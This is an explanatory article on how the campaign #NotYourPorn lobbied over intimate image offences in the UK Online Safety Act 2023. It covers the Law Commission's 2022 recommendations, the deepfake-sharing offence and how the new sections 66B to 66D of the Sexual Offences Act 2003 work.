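# NotYourPorn's lobbying on intimate image offences in the UK Online Safety Act 2023

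## The old law and the Law Commission's review, 2015 to 2022

#NotYourPorn is a British campaign against intimate image abuse: taking, making or sharing a sexual, nude or similarly private image of someone without their consent, or threatening to share one. Its campaigners answered an official consultation on the subject in 2021. They went on to lobby over the Online Safety Act 2023, a statute mainly about the duties of internet platforms, through which Parliament also created new offences of sharing and threatening to share intimate images. The design of those offences came largely from the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that recommends reforms of the law of England and Wales to the government. To judge what the campaign could have influenced, one has to know how the law stood beforehand and what the Commission had already proposed.

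Kate Isaacs founded the campaign in 2019, according to the BBC's *Deepfaked*. Elena Michael directs it, and One Young World, an organisation for young leaders, describes her as its co-founder in the profile *Elena Michael*. The German broadcaster DW traced the launch to the case of a woman who found that someone had hacked her iCloud account and posted sensitive material from it on Pornhub. That origin helps explain why the campaign first targeted the business carrying the images more than the individual uploading them. Its mission statement, reprinted by the allied campaign #MyImageMyChoice, was to "hold the porn industry accountable" for distributing and commercialising non-consensual material. In late 2021, the journalist Sophie Gallagher described #NotYourPorn in *My life came shattering down* as a campaign to make hosting such content illegal.

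In 2020 Pornhub removed every video uploaded by unverified users, which was most of its content. The BBC credits Isaacs's activism with contributing to this, while One Young World presents the deletion as the result of an investigation by the campaign and the Sunday Times. The BBC's account is more plausible, since DW counted #NotYourPorn as one of 75 organisations supporting another campaign against the site, Traffickinghub.

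The existing offences applied only to individuals who acted with the required motive, and did not cover hosting.

### Offences that turned on motive

No single offence in England and Wales covered the taking and sharing of intimate images. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse*, a summary of its 2022 report, describes a patchwork of offences that had developed over time.

| Offence | Conduct | Motive to prove | A notable gap |
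|---|---|---|---|
| Voyeurism (Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 67) | Recording someone doing a private act | Sexual gratification | Applied only where a person would reasonably expect privacy |
| Upskirting (section 67A) | Recording genitals or buttocks underneath clothing | Sexual gratification, or humiliation, alarm or distress | No images of breasts |
| Disclosure, or "revenge porn" (Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, section 33) | Sharing a private sexual image | Distress to the person shown | No images that became sexual through alteration |
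| Threats (a later amendment to section 33) | Threatening to share a private sexual image | Distress to the person shown | No threats made for other reasons |
| Breastfeeding voyeurism (a 2022 amendment to section 67A) | Recording someone breastfeeding | Sexual gratification, or humiliation, alarm or distress | Recording only |

The threats offence followed a public campaign by the domestic abuse charity Refuge. The Victims' Commissioner, an official who speaks for victims of crime, also wanted it. In her February 2021 statement, *Victims Commissioner responds to Law Commission proposals around intimate image based abuse*, she complained that piecemeal changes had left "illogical gaps in the law". Defence lawyers largely agreed. Garden Court Chambers' *Garden Court Crime Team responds to Law Commission consultation* calls the legislation a "patchwork, ad-hoc jumble", though the barristers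 also foresaw problems with the proposed replacements.

The harm done by the motive requirement was clearest in the 2015 disclosure offence. *What is Intimate Image Abuse?*, by SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, quotes the offence as disclosing "a private sexual photograph or film" without consent and with the intention of causing the person distress. The prosecution had to prove both the disclosure without consent and the intention. Gallagher reported the case of Georgie Matthews, who learned in 2020 that someone had put intimate photographs of her online. Police investigated from May to December, and then the person responsible confessed in a text message. Although the confession proved the sharing, it made no difference because the sender also wrote that they "never meant to hurt" her, which undercut the case for intention.

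A petition by #MyImageMyChoice includes a similar account from a woman who was told by police that she could not prove her former partner had meant to distress her. Proof was not the only problem. The Law Commission heard from those it consulted that people share such images as a joke, for money, for status among friends, in exchange for other images, or for no reason they could name. None of this amounts to an intention to cause distress, even if the distress is predictable.

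It is harder to say how many cases failed for this reason. According to a count cited by the Law Commission, police recorded at least 28,201 reports of disclosing private sexual images between April 2015 and December 2021. A government spokesman said in July 2022, in The Independent's *Government told to criminalise ‘downblousing’ and sharing pornographic deepfakes*, that courts had convicted nearly 1,000 abusers under the 2015 law. That is roughly one conviction for every 28 reports. Investigations also collapse for other reasons, such as when police cannot identify the sender, and these totals do not separate one reason from another. They are consistent with a badly drafted offence but do not prove that the drafting was to blame.

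The offence also excluded images that were private and sexual only because they had been altered. A man who pasted a colleague's face into a pornographic video and sent it round the office to distress her did not commit a disclosure offence. Prosecutors could sometimes use harassment or communications offences instead. The law professors McGlynn and Rackley (2021) pointed out in *Intimate Image Abuse*, a briefing on the consultation, that Scotland and Australia already covered altered images. The technology was fairly well known by then. One website that digitally stripped photographs of women received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021, according to a press report that the Law Commission cites.

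Complainants under the 2015 offence also lacked the automatic anonymity that complainants in voyeurism and upskirting cases received because those were sexual offences. A woman who reported that strangers were sharing her pictures therefore risked being named in the press.

### The review and its limits

In November 2018, before #NotYourPorn existed, the Law Commission published a scoping report on abusive online communications that found a compelling case for reviewing the law on intimate images. The Ministry of Justice asked for that review in 2019, according to the Commission's project page, *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. McGlynn and Rackley attribute the request to a sustained effort by a wide coalition of politicians, survivors and academics. #NotYourPorn, founded that same year, may have added to pressure that already existed.

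The terms of reference required the Commission to look for gaps in the existing offences, to consider technology that produces realistic sexual images, and to respect human rights, including freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They excluded several subjects, of which platform liability mattered most to #NotYourPorn. The government was working on that separately, so the review would concern only "the liability of individual offenders". The campaign's original demand, a law against hosting, was therefore outside the review and would have to wait for the Online Safety Bill.

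The consultation ran from 26 February to 27 May 2021 and drew 354 written responses. The Law Commission's *Appendix 1* lists #NotYourPorn and Georgie Matthews among the respondents, along with police forces, the Bar Council, the Crown Prosecution Service, Refuge, the dating company Bumble and several medical bodies. 136 respondents chose to stay anonymous. Because the appendix gives only names, it shows that the campaign took part but not what it asked for or whether it changed anyone's mind at the Commission.

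The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation response* (2021) asked for one straightforward offence and a definition that included deepfakes. #NotYourPorn may well have agreed, but inferring the content of its submission from those of its allies would be guesswork.

The Law Commission's consultation paper already proposed to cover altered images and deepfakes, as McGlynn and Rackley noted while the consultation was still open. It also proposed anonymity for every complainant, which a police and crime commissioner welcomed in *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims*, the Law Commission's press release from the day the consultation opened. So the responses could strengthen or weaken these ideas, but they did not introduce them.

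Over 300 consultees, more than four in five of those who responded, supported an offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive. This figure does not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and many had a stake in the outcome. But the Law Commission could cite their support when it recommended such an offence.

### The framework of July 2022

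The Law Commission published its final report on 7 July 2022. The legal blog post *Sexting* (2022) reproduces all 54 recommendations. A person would commit the base offence, the lowest tier, by intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do, whatever the motive. Only magistrates would try it, and the maximum sentence would be six months.

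The word "intentionally" would protect someone who sends a file by accident or photographs a room without noticing a person undressed in the background. Defendants would also have a defence of reasonable excuse, covering purposes such as evidence for a court, genuine medical needs and the public interest, but they would have to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The Commission also excluded ordinary family pictures of young children. Consent would have the same meaning as in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and would apply only to the particular act, so a person who agreed to pose for a photograph would not have consented to its publication by doing so.

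Above the base offence come three that carry a maximum of two or three years in the Crown Court:

- Taking or sharing without consent, and without reasonable belief in consent, so that someone can look at the image for sexual gratification.
- Taking or sharing without consent in order to cause the person humiliation, alarm or distress. Here the recommended wording has no "reasonable belief" element at all.
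- Threatening to share an intimate image, either intending the victim to fear that the threat will come true or being reckless about it. The threat counts even if the image does not exist.

A fifth offence, installing equipment to take an intimate image without consent, was a response to reports of hidden cameras in toilets and holiday lets.

During the consultation, McGlynn and Rackley had argued for a single offence instead of tiers, partly because tiers rank victims by the offender's state of mind. The Law Commission replied that the tiers reflected culpability rather than harm, much as the law distinguishes murder from manslaughter. It also recommended that a court unable to find the aggravating motive should be able to convict of the base offence instead. That would have fixed the problem in the Matthews case, where doubt about motive ended the case. It does not fully answer the professors'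 objection, because someone who shared images purely for money would face at most six months in prison, however many people saw them, while someone who sent one picture to one person out of spite could face years. This result is awkward for NotYourPorn, whose campaign began with the commercial trade in such images.

A single definition of an intimate image would apply to all the offences. The image must be sexual, nude or partially nude, or show someone using the toilet. Whether it is sexual depends on what a reasonable person would think, and "partially nude" includes genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear. Because the test depends on what the image shows rather than what the person was wearing, it covers upskirting and "downblousing" (photographs down a woman's top) without naming either. The definition excludes things ordinarily seen on a public street, such as kissing,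 with an exception to protect breastfeeding.

The Commission would also have excluded the sharing of images already shared in public with the subject's consent, unless the person had since withdrawn consent and the sharer knew it. "Public" included places that charge for entry. McGlynn and Rackley had asked the Commission to make sure that the law protected material sold to subscribers on sites like OnlyFans, and this wording seems to leave some of it unprotected. The Commission would treat secret recordings differently. Gallagher wrote of a woman whose private webcam session someone had recorded and uploaded without her agreement. The Commission regarded a screenshot of a live video call as "taking" an image, and it saw resharing a non-consensual upload as potentially very harmful.

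The report recommended that every complainant have lifetime anonymity and help in giving evidence, such as screens or a video link. It also recommended that prosecutors not have to prove that the victim had suffered harm. Critics soon used that recommendation to argue against another part of the report.

### Sharing a deepfake, but not making one

A deepfake is an image or video altered or generated with software so that it appears to show a real person, in this context naked or in a sexual act. Nudification is a variant in which software turns a photograph of a clothed person into an apparent nude. Under the framework, sharing or threatening to share either kind of image would be an offence on the same terms as for a real photograph. Making one would remain legal, provided the person shown was an adult.

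The Law Commission accepted that making such images might be common and could do similar harm to other forms of abuse. But it concluded from the evidence that most of the harm came when somebody shared the image or threatened to. Colette Allen, who hosts a news programme on a media law podcast, set out more of the full report's reasoning in a critical comment on Inforrm, a media law blog. By her account, the Commission reasoned that a person who never learns that a deepfake of her exists suffers little or no harm, whereas taking a secret photograph invades privacy more tangibly and violates sexual autonomy whether or not she finds out. Given the slight harm of making a deepfake, Allen wrote, the Commission considered that a criminal offence would interfere disproportionately with the maker's freedom of expression.

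Allen thought this inconsistent. She argued that the Commission, by refusing to make proof of harm an element of any of the offences, had conceded that the wrong lies in the act itself. She reasoned that it could therefore hardly excuse making deepfakes on the ground that doing so causes too little harm.

The charge of contradiction does not quite work, because whether a type of conduct is harmful enough to criminalise is a separate question from whether the prosecution must prove harm in each case. Drink-driving is a crime because it tends to kill people, but nobody has to show that a given drunk driver hurt anyone. The Law Commission said it left harm out of the offences because harm is hard to prove, and requiring proof would burden victims and cause prosecutions to fail. These practical reasons do not imply that harm is irrelevant to deciding what conduct should be a crime.

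Allen's comparison between taking and making is stronger. According to her, the report itself called the making of non-consensual deepfakes a "violation of the subject's sexual autonomy". If taking a secret photograph is criminal because it violates autonomy whether or not the victim knows, then the exclusion of making depends entirely on the word "tangible". The distinction has some merit, because a hidden camera captures a fact about someone's body that she had kept private, while a deepfake reveals nothing true about her. But the Commission would also have criminalised installing a camera that never recorded anything, because the installation is "violating" in itself. If that should be a crime, it is hard to see why making a pornographic deepfake video of a colleague should not be.

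Her other arguments varied in strength. She argued that anyone who makes such an image creates the risk that it will leak, through hacking or otherwise. She also noted that making an indecent image of a child was already an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, though the case for protecting children rests on more than autonomy. On expression, she replied that women have rights too, and that they withdraw from public life online when any holiday photograph can be turned into an intimate image. She cited research by Jonathon Penney suggesting that online abuse chills women's speech more than men's. This is a fair reply to an analysis that considers only the maker's rights, though it does not establish how much of the chilling effect comes from private making and how much from the fear of circulation. Arguments for a creation offence were made again after the Act became law.

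### Possession, links and religious dress

The Law Commission decided against recommending an offence of possessing an intimate image without consent, mainly for practical reasons. An offence wide enough to catch a man who downloads stolen photographs could also catch a former partner who has forgotten what is in an old backup, and police could not act on every report. The Commission thought the worst cases would end in sharing or threats anyway, and it counted sending a retained picture back to the person in it as sharing. It added that if Parliament wanted a possession offence, the offence should apply only where the victim had never agreed to the defendant having the image.

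The Commission treated links similarly. Sending someone a link to a file in one's own storage would count as sharing, because it makes the image available, but telling a friend where to find a video that a third person had already posted would not. The Commission saw some wrongdoing in this "secondary sharing" but thought it less serious than the original act, and feared that including it would make the offence much harder to enforce. Under this approach, if people across a town passed round the address of a single upload, only the uploader would commit an offence, although for the woman in the video the spreading may be the worse part.

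The hardest of these exclusions concerned images that are intimate by the standards of a religion or culture, such as a photograph of a Muslim woman without the hijab she wears in public. The Commission had tentatively suggested covering some of these images, but only in the more serious offences. McGlynn and Rackley objected that minority women would then face a higher threshold than anyone else, and they proposed adapting an Australian civil law. That law prohibits posting an image of a person without the religious or cultural attire she consistently wears in public, if she could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances shown. It exempts a defendant who did not know of her practice.

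In the end the Law Commission excluded these images. It acknowledged that sharing them can do serious harm, but reasoned that a definition that varied with belief would make the boundary of the crime uncertain, and that a defendant might not know the picture was intimate to the person in it. The Australian model partly addresses both concerns, since it relies on visible habit and has an exception for ignorance. The model's advocates admitted that its several thresholds would make prosecutions difficult. The Commission asked the government to consider separately whether the law did enough about people who expose others to so-called honour-based abuse.

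The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online*, issued on the day of the report, welcomed the move to offences based on consent and urged the same basis for the cyberflashing offence (sending someone an unsolicited genital image) already in the Online Safety Bill. The government did not commit to legislating until 25 November 2022, when the Justice Secretary, Dominic Raab (2022), wrote to Sir Nicholas Green at the Commission. In the letter, *Intimate Image Abuse*, Raab said that the government would legislate when parliamentary time allowed, and that he aimed to bring some of the measures forward by adding them to the Bill.

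## How #NotYourPorn lobbied on the Online Safety Bill, 2021 to 2023

The government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, the same month that the Law Commission's consultation closed. The Bill would require internet companies to manage the risks of illegal material and material harmful to children on their services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce those duties. The BBC explained that Ofcom could act against a website anywhere in the world if it enabled harm to people in the UK. #NotYourPorn had set out to hold pornography sites accountable for the content they hosted, so the Bill was the obvious one for it to lobby on.

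Campaigners also had a reason to want new criminal offences in the same Bill, because platforms' duties would depend heavily on what the criminal law prohibited. Most important would be a schedule of priority offences, which platforms would have to act against proactively. Clare McGlynn, one of the two law professors who had briefed on the consultation, explained this to MPs in May 2022, in a session transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Second sitting) Debate*. She said criminalising the distribution of deepfakes would take only a few words, because Scots law already covered altered images. If MPs also added the Scottish offences to the schedule, she said, platforms would have to follow that higher standard across the UK.

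### Two joint briefings, September 2021

Gallagher pointed out that the draft did not mention image-based abuse. In September 2021, #NotYourPorn signed two documents meant to change this. One was *The Online Safety Bill and Online Harms Against Women* (2021), which the Centenary Action Group, a coalition on women's political representation, published with sixteen other organisations and an Oxford researcher. The signatories wanted intimate image abuse to become a sexual offence that required no proof of motive. They also asked for automatic anonymity for everyone who reported it, more protection for complainants at trial, and civil legal aid for victims who needed advice.

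They opposed a motive requirement partly because motive is hard to prove. They also argued that abusers rarely have a single motive, and that a statute listing motives will go out of date as new abusive subcultures form. This is a good argument against an offence that always requires a particular motive. It has less force against the Law Commission's eventual scheme, which includes a base offence with no such requirement.

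The same groups backed a proposal by McGlynn and her colleague Erika Rackley for a regulator that could order the removal of images and help victims find counselling and legal support. They also wanted ministers to keep "legal but harmful" content in the Bill, and they objected to the Law Commission's plan to make the cyberflashing offence depend on the sender's intentions.

#NotYourPorn was also one of fourteen named supporters of the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *VAWG Principles for the Online Safety Bill* (2021), where the initials stand for violence against women and girls. Many of the demands were the same. This document was more specific about pornography, however: its supporters wanted the Bill to name commercial porn websites, and they wanted a regulator with the power to issue takedown notices to scrutinise those sites more closely than others. That was the demand nearest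 to the campaign's original purpose. The supporters also wanted deepfakes in the definition of the offence, a code of practice on online violence against women and girls, and a tenth of the revenue from the Digital Services Tax for specialist support services.

#NotYourPorn's signature on a document shows that the group was willing to support the demands in it, but not who came up with them or drafted them. The longer edition of the principles carries the names of two academics, Fiona Vera-Gray and McGlynn. Some of the demands, such as anonymity, were already in the Law Commission's consultation paper.

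Nobody from #NotYourPorn sat on three panels that gave oral evidence in Parliament, though several of its allies did. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened its hearing on the draft Bill with the children's charity NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation. The witnesses at the session recorded in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Pornography and its impact on violence against women and girls* (2022) were McGlynn and representatives of the NSPCC, of Glitch, a charity concerned with online abuse of Black women, and of CEASE, a group that campaigns on sexual exploitation. Jessica Eagelton of Refuge appeared beside McGlynn in the Bill committee that same month. #NotYourPorn may still have reached MPs through written submissions or private meetings, which are harder to trace.

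### The public case for changing the Bill

Isaacs told Gallagher in late 2021 that the Bill was "flimsy to put it lightly", and warned of another decade of abuse if the government did not act. The description was fair on image abuse, since the draft contained nothing about it.

Early in 2022, Elena Michael argued in openDemocracy's *Survivors of online sexual abuse are fighting for justice* that the Bill would not tackle intimate image abuse unless it specifically identified online violence against women and girls. She reasoned that legislators could not deal with a problem whose particular forms they did not understand. A joint committee of MPs and peers had recently acknowledged how widespread such abuse was, but had not recommended any specific measure against it.

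Janaya Walker gave the Bill committee a fuller reason for the same demand. She argued that if platforms' duties followed a list of offences, platforms would do little about abuse that Parliament had not yet criminalised, whereas a general definition would still apply as technology changed. That reasoning works for companies' duties, but it does not show that an offence committed by individuals needs to mention women. The government's own figures suggest otherwise, since one in seven women aged 18 to 34 had experienced threats to share intimate images, as had one in nine men. Michael's claim was too strong as she put it. Parliament eventually wrote a sharing offence that protects any "person", and dealt with women and girls separately through guidance to platforms.

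### Objections from sex workers and defenders of free speech

Michael also complained that sex workers "don't even get a glance in this legislation". One example was Madison Elliott, the webcam performer who had been secretly recorded. By 2020 the clips had spread to more than 70 websites and to WhatsApp groups in her home town. According to Gallagher, the police told Elliott that she could allege harassment but not "revenge porn", because of her work. Michael said that #NotYourPorn's recommendations took account of people in Elliott's position.

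Many sex workers opposed the Bill. Venus, who helped run the group Sex and Rage UK, told openDemocracy that vague wording about harmful content would lead platforms to remove lawful adult material, which would cost performers income and push the work underground. In April 2022 the English Collective of Prostitutes urged supporters to have Clause 16 removed, calling it an attempt to criminalise sex workers' online advertising. Dawson (2022) explained in *Will the Online Safety Bill really stop deepfake porn?* that platforms would have to act against "inciting or controlling prostitution for gain" and would probably delete sex workers' advertisements, leaving them to find clients in more dangerous ways. Countess Diamond of United Sex Workers suspected that ministers had added the deepfake offence to win support for the rest of the Bill.

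Free-speech advocates and technology companies had a related objection. Google warned that companies afraid of criminal sanctions would remove too much content. Lulu Freemont of the trade body techUK told MPs that small firms in particular might restrict lawful content because they had no lawyers to explain the rules.

Michael replied that protecting one person's rights should not have to come at the expense of another's. In *VAWG Principles for the Online Safety Bill*, Vera-Gray and McGlynn developed the point by arguing that abuse itself silences women, an argument Colette Allen later used about deepfakes. They called the supposed conflict with free expression a "false dichotomy". Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a Girlguiding survey in which 43% of girls admitted holding back opinions on social media for fear of criticism, but no online safety law should prevent criticism.

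The argument also does not cover the mechanism that worried the sex workers. A platform usually cannot tell whether the person in an explicit video agreed to its publication, and the easiest way to avoid the question is to ban explicit videos. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat peer who had worked on such policies, described this as an advantage in the Lords in July 2023, because a platform whose own rules forbid nudity can take an image down without asking about consent. Such a ban helps someone whose ex-partner has posted her photographs get them removed quickly, but it also stops sex workers from selling their own on the platform. #NotYourPorn had also signed a briefing in favour of keeping duties on "legal but harmful" content, the part of the Bill that Venus feared most. Michael's concern for sex workers was much easier to reconcile with an offence confined to sharing without consent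 than with those wider duties.

### Isaacs's testimony and the announcement of November 2022

In autumn 2022 Isaacs revealed publicly for the first time, to the BBC, that someone had made a pornographic deepfake of her. The maker had taken her face from television interviews about the campaign, put it on a performer's body and posted the result on Twitter with her name tagged. Commenters threatened to follow her home, rape her and film it. People also published her home and work addresses. Twitter took the material down after a colleague reported it, but Isaacs withdrew from campaigning for a time, which she believed had been the purpose.

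She used the experience to argue that the Bill was already out of date. She said that making a deepfake took training when officials first drafted the Bill, but that anyone could now do it with an app. She wanted app makers to detect sexual content and held them culpable if they did not try. She was mostly arguing about the creation of images, which the Law Commission had decided to leave lawful, and about the companies supplying the tools. The offence that ministers were about to promise covered only sharing images.

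She also did not know who had made the video, a problem that redrafting the law would not solve. A deepfake maker whom the BBC called Gorkem, and who had no known connection to her video, said he would find another hobby if the authorities could trace him. Chris Evans, a barrister quoted by Dawson, doubted that the police had the resources to pursue anonymous offenders and expected most prosecutions to involve suspects the victim already knew.

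The testimony reached a large audience at a useful moment. On 25 November 2022, the day of Raab's letter to the Law Commission, ministers announced in *New laws to better protect victims from abuse of intimate images* (2022) that they would amend the Bill to criminalise sharing deepfakes. According to *Jess Davies*, a profile by the publisher Hachette of the presenter of the BBC's accompanying documentary, campaigners used the film to lobby for that change. But the Law Commission had recommended it four months earlier, so the broadcast can at most have helped persuade ministers to act on advice they already had.

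The Law Commission explained that measures on taking intimate images would have to wait for later legislation. Andrea Simon, director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, welcomed the focus on consent but said the offences came nowhere near addressing the range of violence women face online.

Isaacs was also divided. In December she told Dawson that these were "huge wins", but that image-based sexual abuse needed separate laws, a dedicated team, and review and updating "almost yearly". One reason for separate legislation was that this Bill had been long delayed and would fall if Parliament did not pass it by April. Another was its limited scope. A minister later conceded that the Bill's "parameters" prevented the government from including everything the Law Commission had proposed. But the later legislation had no date, and campaigners who held out for it could have lost the sharing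 offence as well. Yearly review suits guidance to platforms better than criminal law, because people need to know in advance what is illegal.

### From the Lords to Royal Assent

The Bill reached the Lords on 18 January 2023, according to UK Parliament. That month Glitch and the End Violence Against Women Coalition delivered to Downing Street a petition with more than 100,000 signatures that asked for women and girls to be named in the Bill. Survivors of abuse wrote to the Prime Minister while the Lords debated the Bill. The NSPCC's *The letter to the Prime Minister from survivors of abuse* lists the television personality Sharon Gaffka and the broadcaster Charlie Webster among the signatories.

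On 27 June 2023 ministers set out the sharing offences (UK government, *Government crackdown on image-based abuse*, 2023), and two days later they tabled a larger set of amendments (UK government, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023). Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay introduced the offences in the Lords on 6 July. He told peers that the amendments would replace the 2015 disclosure offence with four new sexual offences, and he called this only the first stage of reform (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The Lords approved the change that day.

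In the same sitting Parkinson refused the September 2021 briefing's request to base the cyberflashing offence on consent. He said a consent test would expose victims to cross-examination about whether they had agreed to receive the picture. Lord Clement-Jones replied that the image-sharing offence Parkinson was about to introduce was also based on consent. Parkinson also argued, more convincingly, that sharing someone's intimate image without permission is wrong in itself, while sending an unrequested picture, such as one of a naked protester, need not be.

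The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 12 September, and the Bill became law when it received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. It met several of the demands that #NotYourPorn had backed.

| Demand in the 2021 briefings | Position at Royal Assent |
|---|---|
| A sexual offence of sharing, with no motive to prove | Enacted |
| Automatic anonymity for complainants | Enacted |
| Deepfakes within the offence | Enacted for sharing, but not for making |
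| Women and girls named in the Bill | Enacted |
| A code of practice on violence against women and girls | Replaced by Ofcom guidance |
| A regulator able to order the removal of particular images | Not enacted |
| Civil legal aid for victims | Not in the government's amendments |
| A cyberflashing offence based on consent | Rejected in favour of one based on the sender's purpose |
| Duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults | Dropped |

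Two of these results need some qualification. In *Women and girls are now named in the Online Safety Bill*, the charity Glitch counted seven mentions of women and girls but could not say how much weaker guidance would be than a code, since neither is formally binding. *New Protections for Private and Intimate Images and Videos* (O'Connell, 2023) criticised the lack of any obligation on platforms to take images down. The new offences imposed no such obligation, but the rest of the Bill did impose duties concerning illegal content. A victim could not use those duties to get an order against a particular photograph.

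### Who persuaded the government

Ministers gave most of the credit to Maria Miller, the Conservative MP for Basingstoke. They named her and the Law Commission in November 2022 and again in June 2023. The second time, they also named Georgia Harrison, a reality television star whose former partner went to prison for sharing a sexual video of her. In the Lords, Parkinson thanked Miller and the Commission. Baroness Merron, for Labour, extended the thanks to "so many other campaigners" without naming them.

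Maria Miller says that she took up the subject after a constituent approached her in 2014, five years before #NotYourPorn existed, and that the government's amendments reflected ones she had tabled in November 2022. The resemblance is not strong evidence of her influence, because she and the government were both working from the Law Commission's report. But her long involvement is well documented, and as an MP of the governing party she could table amendments in the Commons, which no outside campaign could do.

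Ministers had promised the offences seven months before they credited Harrison, so her campaign probably did more to make the reform urgent than to shape its content. Refuge had already campaigned successfully for the 2021 offence of threatening to share images. The End Violence Against Women Coalition had argued since at least the consultation that the test should be consent.

McGlynn (2023) highlighted individual survivors. Keeley Richards-Shaw, whom newspapers named in 2015 after her former partner was sentenced, was the first of many to call for anonymity, and McGlynn supported her with a survey in which 75% of the public agreed. McGlynn also credited Georgie Matthews with campaigning against the motive requirement and the artist Helen Mort with speaking out about deepfakes. Her account in *AI and Online Safety* of the separate campaign for guidance on women and girls lists Refuge, Glitch,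 the NSPCC and several others as partners, but not #NotYourPorn.

None of these accounts links #NotYourPorn to a particular clause. Dawson came closest at the time, attributing the November 2022 announcement to both the Law Commission and "the tireless work of activists like Isaacs". One Young World's profile of Michael goes further, saying that the campaign "played a role in shaping" the Act, but it does not say which part or how. The same profile lists Harrison among more than 450 survivors whom #NotYourPorn had supported. It does not describe that support, which may have been personal rather than political. If the support included help with Harrison's campaign, #NotYourPorn had an indirect connection to someone the government publicly credited.

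## The sharing offence in the Act and how it works

Section 188 of the Online Safety Act 2023 added the new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which also covers voyeurism. Section 66B of the 2003 Act now contains the offences, section 66C the exemptions and section 66D the definitions. The three sections apply only in England and Wales and have been in force since 31 January 2024.

Parliament repealed the 2015 disclosure offence from the same day, but it still applies to earlier conduct, as the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK* explains. If a man posted his former partner's pictures in 2023, prosecutors must still show that he meant to distress her, even if she went to the police recently.

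### The base offence

Under section 66B(1), the prosecution has to prove that the defendant intentionally shared a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. It also has to prove that the person did not consent to the sharing and that the defendant did not reasonably believe that they did; the defendant's motive is irrelevant.

Consent can be specific to one act of sharing, or general enough to cover it. A model who tells a photographer to publish whatever he likes from a session has given general consent. A woman who sends her boyfriend a picture has not, just by sending it, agreed to him showing it to his brother. Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out. A man who never asked could still have had good reason to think she agreed, but simply assuming she wouldn't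 mind will often not be enough. The barrister Mainwaring (2024), in *Sexual Offences in the Online Safety Act 2023*, compares this test of reasonable belief to the one for sexual assault.

Two parts of the offence's wording extend it to deepfakes. The words "appears to show" mean the prosecution need not prove that the body in the picture is the complainant's. The definition of "photograph" and "film" also includes anything made or altered by computer, or in any other way, that looks like a photograph or film. Nudified images meet both conditions because the software keeps a woman's real face and generates the body, and the result looks like a photograph of her undressed. A cartoon of her would not be covered, because it does not look like a photograph or film. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's circular for police, *Online Safety Act* (2024), adds that the wording would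 cover a genuine photograph of someone's identical twin.

Section 66B does not exempt a deepfake that its maker has labelled as fake. A caption does not change whose face is in the picture, even if a defendant might argue that it stops the image from "appearing" to show anyone.

### Intent, threats and sentences

Three more serious offences sit above the base offence.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about purpose | Does reasonable belief in consent clear the defendant? | Maximum prison sentence |
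|---|---|---|---|
| Base offence, 66B(1) | Nothing | Yes | Six months |
| Sharing to cause distress, 66B(2) | Intention to cause the person shown alarm, distress or humiliation | No | Two years |
| Sharing for sexual gratification, 66B(3) | Purpose of gratifying the sharer or someone else | Yes | Two years |
| Threatening to share, 66B(4) | Intention that the person shown, or someone who knows them, will fear the threat, or recklessness about it | Consent is not an element | Two years |

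Courts can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both. Only magistrates try the base offence, and its maximum sentence would rise to 51 weeks for offences committed after a long-unimplemented provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 comes into force. The other three offences can go to the Crown Court, where the maximum is two years. The Law Commission had suggested a maximum of two or three years, and Parliament chose two.

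The distress offence does not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant lacked a reasonable belief in the woman's consent. This mainly spares them an argument at trial, because few people who publish an image to distress a woman could reasonably believe she had agreed to its publication.

The Act made a larger change to the law on threats. The earlier offence required an intention to cause distress, but a man who threatens to send pictures to a woman's employer may want money, access to his children, or for her to stay with him. Under section 66B(4), it is enough that he was reckless about whether she would fear he would carry out the threat, and the offence applies even if the pictures do not exist.

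If a court acquits someone of sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification, it can convict them of the base offence instead. In a case like Georgie Matthews's, the sender's confession alone would now be strong evidence of the base offence.

### Excuses, anonymity and the sex offenders' register

A defendant charged with the base offence can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that they had a reasonable excuse. The burden of proof is usually on the prosecution, which must disprove a reasonable belief in consent. The circular's example of a reasonable excuse is giving an image to a police officer to help prevent or detect a crime.

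The Law Commission wanted the Act to list reasonable excuses for sharing, but Parliament left "reasonable excuse" undefined. Courts can still accept every excuse the Commission proposed, but a journalist deciding whether to publish has less guidance in advance.

Complainants have automatic anonymity because these are sexual offences. The drafters had to adapt the rule for threats, since the person who receives a threat may not be the person in the picture. If a man tells a woman's father that he will post photographs of her, Schedule 14 to the Online Safety Act 2023 treats both of them as victims for the purpose of anonymity.

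Notification, usually called being on the sex offenders' register, applies only to sharing for sexual gratification. An adult offender goes on the register only if the victim was under 18 or the court imposed imprisonment, detention in hospital or a community sentence of at least 12 months. An offender under 18 does so only if sentenced to at least 12 months' imprisonment. These thresholds closely follow the Law Commission's recommendation. A man who posts his former wife's pictures to ruin her career could go to prison for two years without going on the register, while one who sends a single picture to a friend for sexual gratification could go on it after a 12-month community sentence. The distinction makes some sense if the register is meant to track sexual risk, but it makes the choice of charge important.

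### What counts as an intimate state

Section 66D lists five kinds of image. One shows a person taking part in what a reasonable person would consider a sexual act. Another shows a person doing something else that a reasonable person would consider sexual, such as posing explicitly. The other three show exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts; urination or defecation; and personal care connected with urination, defecation, or genital or anal discharge.

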